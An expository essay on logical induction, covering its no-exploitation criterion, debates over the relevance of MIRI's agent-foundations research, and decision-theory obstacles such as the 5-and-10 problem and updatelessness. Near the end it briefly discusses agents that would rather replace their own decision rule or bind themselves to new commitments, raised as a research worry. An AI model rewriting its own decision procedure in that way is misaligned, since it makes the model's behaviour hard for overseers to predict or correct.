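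To see why, suppose the axioms leave an endless series of yes-or-no questions completely open. A trader buys one share in the first answer, then one in the first two answers together, then one in the first three, and so on. If it picks the cheaper answer at each step, the price at least halves each time, so the prices are at most 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the trader spends no more than a dollar in total. Yet if all those answers were true, every share would pay out, and the deductive process will never rule this out. The trader's possible winnings therefore have no limit, which counts as exploitation. Diffractor's trader doesn't need to know the right series of answers. It works through all the sentences and buys more shares as the prices get lower. A logical inductor avoids exploitation because it can raise its prices in response to the purchases.

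The result is odd, because one would expect the beliefs that good reasoning produces to meet a standard of good reasoning. It does not contradict any theorem in the 2016 paper, and a logical inductor still trusts its later prices more than its present ones. One response is to weaken the criterion so that constant prices can pass. Sam Eisenstat did most of the work on a proof that this makes little difference if methods must be universal, meaning that they have to work for any deductive process they are given. Every universal method that meets the weaker criterion also meets the original one.

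Universality is a sensible requirement, since a method that works for only one list of theorems may have the answers built in. LIA meets this requirement. If the proof is right, the choice between the two criteria matters little. But the researcher who reported the theorem did so from memory, said it might need further assumptions, and had not written it up when a reader later asked.

Diffractor's result also implies that, taken literally, no trained model whose probabilities have stopped changing can satisfy the criterion, however good those probabilities are. The criterion is a standard for a learning process, so it cannot be used to grade a finished set of beliefs.

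### The dispute over relevance

Logical induction is part of MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" programme, which tries to describe good reasoning and decision-making from first principles. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, call the programme one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to making advanced AI safe. Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy set out his doubts about the programme in 2017, and many of them apply directly to logical induction.

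Dewey knew of no case in which a complete set of principles of this kind had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. The nearest precedents were Solomonoff's theory and AIXI, an ideal agent built on it. Neither seemed to have been applicable to real systems, though two accomplished machine learning researchers told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration. He also thought that practical approximations might lose most of the properties that made the ideal attractive. Perhaps one could describe a neural network that learns to predict its inputs as an approximation to Solomonoff's method, but he thought the description might still be useless for understanding how the network works or might fail.

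Dewey estimated a chance of about 20% that the programme would significantly help people build safe advanced AI if it matured while little other safety research was done. He lowered this to about 10% because he thought it was more promising to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. These figures cover the whole programme, including its work on decision theory. He thought 10% was enough to justify some funding, partly because few others would pay for such work. In a discussion of his assessment, *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work*, one reader quoted a related argument from the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna that MIRI's work adds to the field's portfolio, even if it is controversial, because it relies on assumptions that other groups are not exploring.

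Soares replied that AIXI was a poor test case because it mostly combined ideas that the field already used. He preferred to compare MIRI's work with that of Claude Shannon, Turing and Thomas Bayes. Bayesian arguments help engineers justify and improve methods that are not exactly Bayesian, and he expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to help in a similar way. He argued that any system that reasons realistically about the world will be uncertain both about the facts and about what follows from them.

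Soares is right that real systems face logical uncertainty. A model faces it when it predicts what a long program will print without running it. But logical induction may not be a useful account of how the model makes that prediction. LIA doesn't give engineers a simple formula to approximate, as Bayes' theorem does. Dewey also thought the research programme was least likely to apply if advanced AI came soon and resembled the machine learning of his day. The leading systems of 2026 are trained neural networks, which supports his doubt on this point.

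Researchers who use logical inductors to study reasoning offer a more modest defence. They don't expect anyone to build one, but they expect practical systems to come close enough to meeting the criterion that many of its lessons will carry over. They also value having a precise, computable example on which to test philosophical ideas. The expectation about practical systems is an intuition, and its supporters concede that much of it could also come from the theory of online learning, which studies predictors that improve as outcomes arrive one by one. Critics answer that the problem changes drastically when computation is limited. Unlike real systems, LIA has no time limit for computing a day's prices.

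"Close enough" also needs a definition. The criterion constrains prices only in the long run, so no finite record of a model's forecasts can show that the model violates it. A researcher could instead choose some simple traders and measure how much they would win from the model over a fixed period. This would meaningfully test the model's consistency, but the result would depend on the choice of traders.

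### What a track record leaves out

Christiano and colleagues find a different gap in the theory. Their example is the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. Their presumption of independence gives an estimate of about N/(ln N)² such pairs below N, which known corrections raise by about 30%. The estimate grows without limit as N increases, which suggests that the conjecture is almost certainly true. A mathematician who notices this argument has a reason to become more confident in the conjecture at once.

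According to Christiano and colleagues, logical induction and similar systems would not automatically respond in this way. They would come to rely on such arguments only after the arguments had predicted well in other cases. The paper compares this with a neural network trained to predict which mathematical statements are true. The network may eventually become good at weighing arguments, but describing how it was trained does not explain what it has learned. Christiano and colleagues want that explanation, and they are mainly interested in using such arguments to reason about neural networks. They think theories like logical induction may help clarify what standards an estimate should meet.

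*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) draws the same distinction. A logical inductor reasons inductively, because it gives more weight to algorithms that have done well so far, whereas the paper's goal is estimates deduced from arguments about the quantity in question. But the paper's requirement that an estimator be unable to predict its own errors resembles the theorem that a logical inductor's current price matches the price it expects to assign later.

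The difference matters most for rare events. Christiano and colleagues consider a logical circuit that receives random inputs, and ask how often it outputs a 1. Telling a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² by random testing would take about 2²⁵⁶ trials, far more than anyone could run. For many circuits, an argument based on the circuit's structure can separate the two cases exponentially faster. Testing whether a neural network would ever make a very rare but disastrous mistake would present the same difficulty. A logical inductor might help decide which arguments about the network to trust, but only if arguments of the same kind had already proved reliable elsewhere.

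## What do its authors say it did not solve?

A logical inductor assigns probabilities, but it doesn't choose what to think about or what to do. Most of the problems Garrabrant and his coauthors list as unsolved come from this limitation. The 2016 paper names some, and Garrabrant described two more in April 2017, after trying to base a theory of decision-making on logical induction.

### Goldbach, Fermat and Mercury

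Under Desideratum 15, a reasoner should be able to concentrate on a particular question. For Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, this could mean working on statements that would imply or refute it. Garrabrant and colleagues say that LIA does not do this and has no obvious mechanism for steering it. They imagine a second program that manages the computing time. It would use a partly trained inductor to estimate which other statements are likely to bear on the conjecture, and would sometimes train the inductor further. They call these ideas "purely speculative".

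Such a manager would need to know roughly how much computation each line of thought will take. Critch, one of the five authors, returned to this point with David Krueger in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). They note that the theory gives no effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner will need for a task, and no upper bound on what a limited reasoner can do.

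Desideratum 16 concerns counterpossibles, which are questions about what would be the case if something logically impossible were true. In 1993, a mathematician could have answered the question "What if Fermat's last theorem is false?" by saying that there would then be non-modular elliptic curves. The theorem's proof in 1994 depended on ruling out curves of this kind. Since then, logic has allowed any answer, including that 1 = 2, because everything follows from a contradiction, but the 1993 answer still seems better.

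The natural way to put such a question to a logical inductor is to ask for the probability of B supposing A:

P(B, given A) = P(A and B) / P(A).

Garrabrant and colleagues have no theorem guaranteeing that a logical inductor gives sensible answers about what would follow if a theorem were false. They see some reason to expect sensible answers before the theorem is proved, because the inductor's probabilities must still allow for its being false. In the limit, however, the probability P(A) that the theorem is false is zero, so the formula for conditional probability, P(A and B)/P(A), gives 0/0.

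Under desideratum 17, old evidence should count in favour of a new theory that explains it. Astronomers knew long before Einstein that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way Newton's equations don't predict. When general relativity accounted for the shift, physicists rightly took this as strong support for the theory. As with Corfield's formula for the cone, an ideal Bayesian could never gain confidence this way, because it would have known from the start that the theory fit the evidence.

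Logical inductors do somewhat better, since they keep finding new patterns in data they already have. Garrabrant and colleagues regard this as a weak solution. A strong solution would explain how to invent a theory like Einstein's, but LIA "invents" theories only by going through every polynomial-time method of detecting patterns. LIA also gives a trader that joins late no credit for the bets it would have won earlier.

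### The option that the agent never takes

A decision-maker can't avoid reasoning about counterpossibles. A program that always takes the same action in a given situation must still evaluate what would happen if it took another, and that supposition contradicts its own code. Garrabrant's first obstacle is a case where this reasoning goes badly wrong.

An agent that chooses 5 or 10 and receives a tenth of the number as its payoff should choose 10. Each day, the agent uses a logical inductor to estimate the payoff of each choice, conditional on making that choice, and picks the one with the higher estimate. Garrabrant constructed a logical inductor for which this agent ends up choosing 5.

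In his construction, one trader starts with most of the money in the market. It makes conditional bets, which lapse if their condition turns out false. It bets that choosing 5 will pay about 0.5 and that choosing 10 will pay about 0, and no other trader has enough money to move these prices much. The agent compares the prices and chooses 5. The trader's first bet was accurate, and its second lapses because the agent did not choose 10. The trader loses nothing, so it can repeat both bets every day. The absurd price for choosing 10 persists because bets against it also lapse, so nobody can profit from correcting it.

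The same problem can arise without markets. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, gives a version that uses only proofs. An agent chooses between $5 and $10. It takes the $5 if it can prove that this gets it more money, and otherwise takes the $10. Consider the sentence "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". If the agent found a proof of this sentence, it would take the $5. "I take the $10" would then be false, and a false statement implies anything, so the whole sentence would be true. The agent can therefore prove that if the sentence is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a sentence can also prove the sentence itself. So an agent that searches for long enough will find the proof and take the $5.

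Demski and Garrabrant say logical induction relaxes the Dutch book standard, and they call it "an early attempt" at a theory like Solomonoff's that covers mathematical uncertainty. They don't credit it with solving the problem of choice. A logically omniscient agent must know its own action in advance, but they point out that a more realistic agent may come to know its action too, so giving up omniscience doesn't remove the difficulty.

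Sam Eisenstat replied to Garrabrant that the example with 5 and 10, as posed, can be fixed by having the inductor give probability 1 to everything already proved and keep its prices consistent with elementary logic every day. It is easy to prove that if the agent chooses 10, the payoff is 1, so the price of "the agent chooses 10 and the payoff is 1" must equal the price of "the agent chooses 10". As long as these prices are not zero, their ratio is 1 however rich the hostile trader is. But Eisenstat regarded the example as only an illustration. The interesting cases are those in which the agent lacks the computing power to prove what its actions lead to and has to generalise from experience, which it doesn't have for actions it never takes.

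Other repairs run into the same lack of data. A reader suggested funding extra traders to keep the probability of every action above some minimum. That doesn't help, because the misleading trader loses money only if the agent actually chooses 10. *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* describes a scheme that Benson-Tilsen worked out with Garrabrant. It gives the traders an action to suppose, collects their bets, and builds a separate set of prices for each action. But it scores traders only on their predictions for the action the agent took. Benson-Tilsen offered it as a baseline and thought it "probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals", meaning false forecasts about untaken actions that nothing corrects. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski looks for a solution that, like Eisenstat's, moves to probability 1 or 0 whenever there is a proof or refutation.

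### Learning by random exploration

The obvious remedy is to make the agent try each option occasionally. If the inductor's probability that the agent will choose 10 falls below some small number ε, the agent chooses 10, and the same rule applies to 5. The misleading trader now loses money whenever the agent explores, so the agent learns the payoff from 10 and chooses it on all but a fraction ε of days.

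This has an obvious cost if some of the actions are disastrous. Garrabrant thought a different flaw was more serious, and he showed it by changing the payoff to

(action + 100 × P(action = 5)) / 1000,

where P is the inductor's probability, that same day, that the agent will choose 5. The agent now gains a little by choosing 10 and a great deal if the inductor expects it to choose 5. If it always chose 5, it would receive (5 + 100)/1000 = 0.105. If it always chose 10, it would receive about 0.010.

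The exploring agent settles on 10. The inductor can't predict when the agent will explore, so on any given day P is the same whichever number the agent picks, and every comparison the agent makes shows 10 yielding 0.005 more. That result is correct for choices the inductor doesn't predict, but the agent also applies it to its regular choices, which the inductor does predict, and so gives up more than nine-tenths of what it could have had.

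This is a form of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a predictor puts a large sum in a closed box only if it expects you to leave a second, smaller sum on the table. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone who explores at random and applies for a job as a security guard, where the interviewer is an excellent judge of character. Stealing might be profitable as a rare random act, because the interviewer may be unable to foresee it, but an applicant who would steal regularly wouldn't get the job. Exploration also leads Garrabrant's agent to defect in a prisoner's dilemma (a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does) against an opponent that tries to imitate it. The agent learns to betray because its random betrayals catch the opponent by surprise, and the opponent then learns to expect betrayal.

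Logical induction is better suited to cases where an agent only has to predict another agent. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, considers programs that read each other's source code before playing a prisoner's dilemma. A program that cooperates only when it has proved that its opponent will cooperate cannot use partial confidence. Levine presents logical induction as one precise way for a limited agent to update its confidence in the opponent while proofs are still being found. The same obstacle arises again if the agent must then work out how its own choice affects an opponent that is predicting it.

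### Promises instead of forecasts

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) address the first obstacle by not using forecasts for untaken actions. They agree with Garrabrant that maximising expected payoff with an inductor's probabilities fails, and they share his reluctance to require a rational agent to randomise.

Their agent consults a collection of hypotheses. Each day a hypothesis recommends one option and promises a reward for it, and the agent estimates the reward it will earn. The theory imposes two conditions. In the long run, the agent's estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average. And if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent estimates, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations, and the total shortfall between the promised and actual rewards in those tests must keep growing.

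In the choice between 5 and 10, one hypothesis recommends 10 every day and promises a payoff of 1. That promise always holds, so the agent can never accumulate evidence against the hypothesis. After some point, the agent's own estimate of its payoff must therefore be at least 1. Since the agent may not overestimate, it must earn 1 on average, which means choosing 10 nearly always. A hypothesis makes promises only about the option it recommends, so it can't lower the agent's estimate of the other option as the rich trader did.

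Oesterheld and colleagues show that a program can meet these conditions by holding an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The highest bidder picks the day's option, pays its bid and keeps the reward. Their agents learn to leave the smaller sum in Newcomb's problem, because with a reliable predictor that choice guarantees the larger one. Garrabrant's variant is harder because choosing 5 on a particular day guarantees only 0.005, so the theorem about guaranteed rewards assures the agent of no more than 0.010. The theory also lacks the logical consistency that makes an inductor's probabilities useful, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether it could be modified to include it.

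### The hidden bit

Garrabrant's second obstacle concerns updatelessness, which means choosing a whole policy from one's prior beliefs rather than choosing each act after learning the facts. Demski and Garrabrant explain its appeal with a card game. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that it is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If the card is low, she loses nothing by showing it. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents a game on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says 50% and she loses 25 cents every time. Before the draw, she would therefore want to commit to hiding her card, although showing it looks better once she holds a low one. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory recommends following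 the policy that would have seemed best beforehand.

Garrabrant's example has the same structure. Each day a bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent knows the bit. A much more powerful predictor doesn't, but can work out what the agent would do in either case. The payoff is

(action + bit × 100 × Q) / 1000,

where Q is the predictor's probability that the agent would choose 5 if the bit were 0. If the predictor foresees the agent's policy, the payoffs are as follows.

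| Policy | Bit is 0 | Bit is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose 10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Always choose 5 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.055 |
| Choose 5 on 0 and 10 on 1 | 0.005 | 0.110 | 0.0575 |

The stronger predictor removes the earlier difficulty because it can foresee exploration as well. Yet the agent still almost always chooses 10, which gives a higher reward whether the bit is 0 or 1. When the bit is 0, there is no bonus to win. When it is 1, the agent can no longer affect what it would have done on a 0. Oesterheld and colleagues' theory doesn't help here, since it concerns only how to get the best reward in the problem the agent currently faces.

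Garrabrant compares the example to poker, and to keeping plausible deniability about whether one knows a secret. He was most worried that an agent that had not yet seen the bit would want to bind itself to a different rule. It is hard to predict what an agent will eventually do if it would rather replace its own way of deciding.

A Bayesian agent could solve the problem by going back to its prior, the probabilities it held before it saw the bit, and choosing a policy from there. A logical inductor has no such prior, because it doesn't get its current prices by updating its first day's prices on the theorems proved since. Its earliest prices are also a poor basis for a policy, since it has to run for a long time before its prices for claims about long computations are any good. By then it may have already computed the facts it was supposed to set aside.

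Garrabrant had tried to supply the missing prior. *Universal Inductors* records that he turned to decision theory after the 2016 paper came out, hoping to make a version of Dai's theory that is updateless about logic. A universal inductor starts with no theorems and takes them in only by conditioning, so an agent could return to the state before any theorems were added. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains why this doesn't work. Suppose the agent needs to be unsure of some digit of pi. A short program can print the digits of pi, while a sequence that matches pi for a long time and then departs from it takes a longer program. A powerful universal inductor favours the simpler sequence, and therefore the right digit, even if nobody has told it that it is dealing with arithmetic.

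Demski and Garrabrant list this combination of updatelessness with logical uncertainty as an open problem. Dai's theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation, whereas a realistic agent has to think of new possibilities as it goes. The earlier self is also less capable, yet it has the harder task of choosing a whole policy. With two actions and ten possible observations, it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies to compare. It is also unclear whether an agent should ignore what it has learned about mathematics indefinitely. An agent that reasons as if it had not yet learned a digit of pi might pay $100 every week, forever, because doing so would benefit it if the digit were different.

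### Can learning and deciding be separated?

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, thinks the difficulty lies in how these problems are set up. In a comment on Finnveden's (2019) post *Formalising decision theory is hard*, Kosoy called the "entire MIRIesque (and academic philosophy) approach to decision theory" confused. Those who take this approach assume that an agent already has a model of the world and ask only how it should act on that model. But a real agent has to learn its model, and Kosoy argued that a type of model is meaningful only together with a method of learning it. If an agent faces Newcomb's problem repeatedly, any method of learning from rewards will lead it to leave the smaller sum, because that earns more.

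The objection targets the wider approach, and logical induction is itself a theory of learning. Still, the objection describes Garrabrant's first obstacle well. His agent takes the inductor's forecasts as given and picks the best option, but its choices determine which forecasts are ever tested. Demski agreed that learning and decision-making should not be treated as separate problems, and his later work with Oesterheld and Conitzer addresses them together.

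Kosoy doubted that every capable agent should have to solve problems like the hidden bit. No agent could learn from experience that its payoff depends on what it would have done in a case that never arose. An agent that can commit to an action in advance, though, can observe how the predictor responds. Demski worried that an agent would make foolish commitments before it had learned much, and Kosoy proposed that commitments expire. Demski also pointed out that an agent using logical induction learns from similar problems anywhere in mathematics, including ones it has never faced, so results about learning from a history of rewards don't carry over directly. He had considered letting such an agent think for a limited time, then fix its policy. A shorter limit makes the agent more updateless but slower to start performing well, and he knew of no principle for choosing the limit.

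Kosoy also wanted researchers to begin with the "grain of truth" problem, finding beliefs that give some probability to how other learning agents really behave. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) meets this condition for Bayesian agents that appear in their own models of the world. It uses an oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about what the agents' own predictor will predict. This approach is an alternative to logical induction for handling self-reference, but it doesn't show how an agent with limited computing power should deal with either of Garrabrant's obstacles.

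### Would an agent keep its own decision rule?

Kosoy accepted that an agent that expects problems like the hidden bit might want to build a successor that can commit itself. An agent design "tiles" if an agent that has it would keep it when modifying itself or building successors. Updateless agents seem likely to tile, since they already act as their earlier selves would have wished, but a contributor to *In defense of open minded UDT* knew of no theorem showing that they do. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski reported a limited tiling result for a decision theory based on logical induction, and he hoped to improve on that result using his work with Martín Soto. *UDT1.01*, a series of posts, addresses the second obstacle more directly. It is an attempt to adapt updateless decision theory to agents with limited computing power, and it includes an algorithm.

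Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility, covering several versions of updateless decision theory. These results are relevant to Garrabrant's worry about agents that would rather decide differently. But according to *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, their theorem assumes a coherent prior and logical omniscience, and an agent using a logical inductor has neither. That work tries to close the gap by replacing all four uses of omniscience in the argument with a single condition on the agent's inductor.
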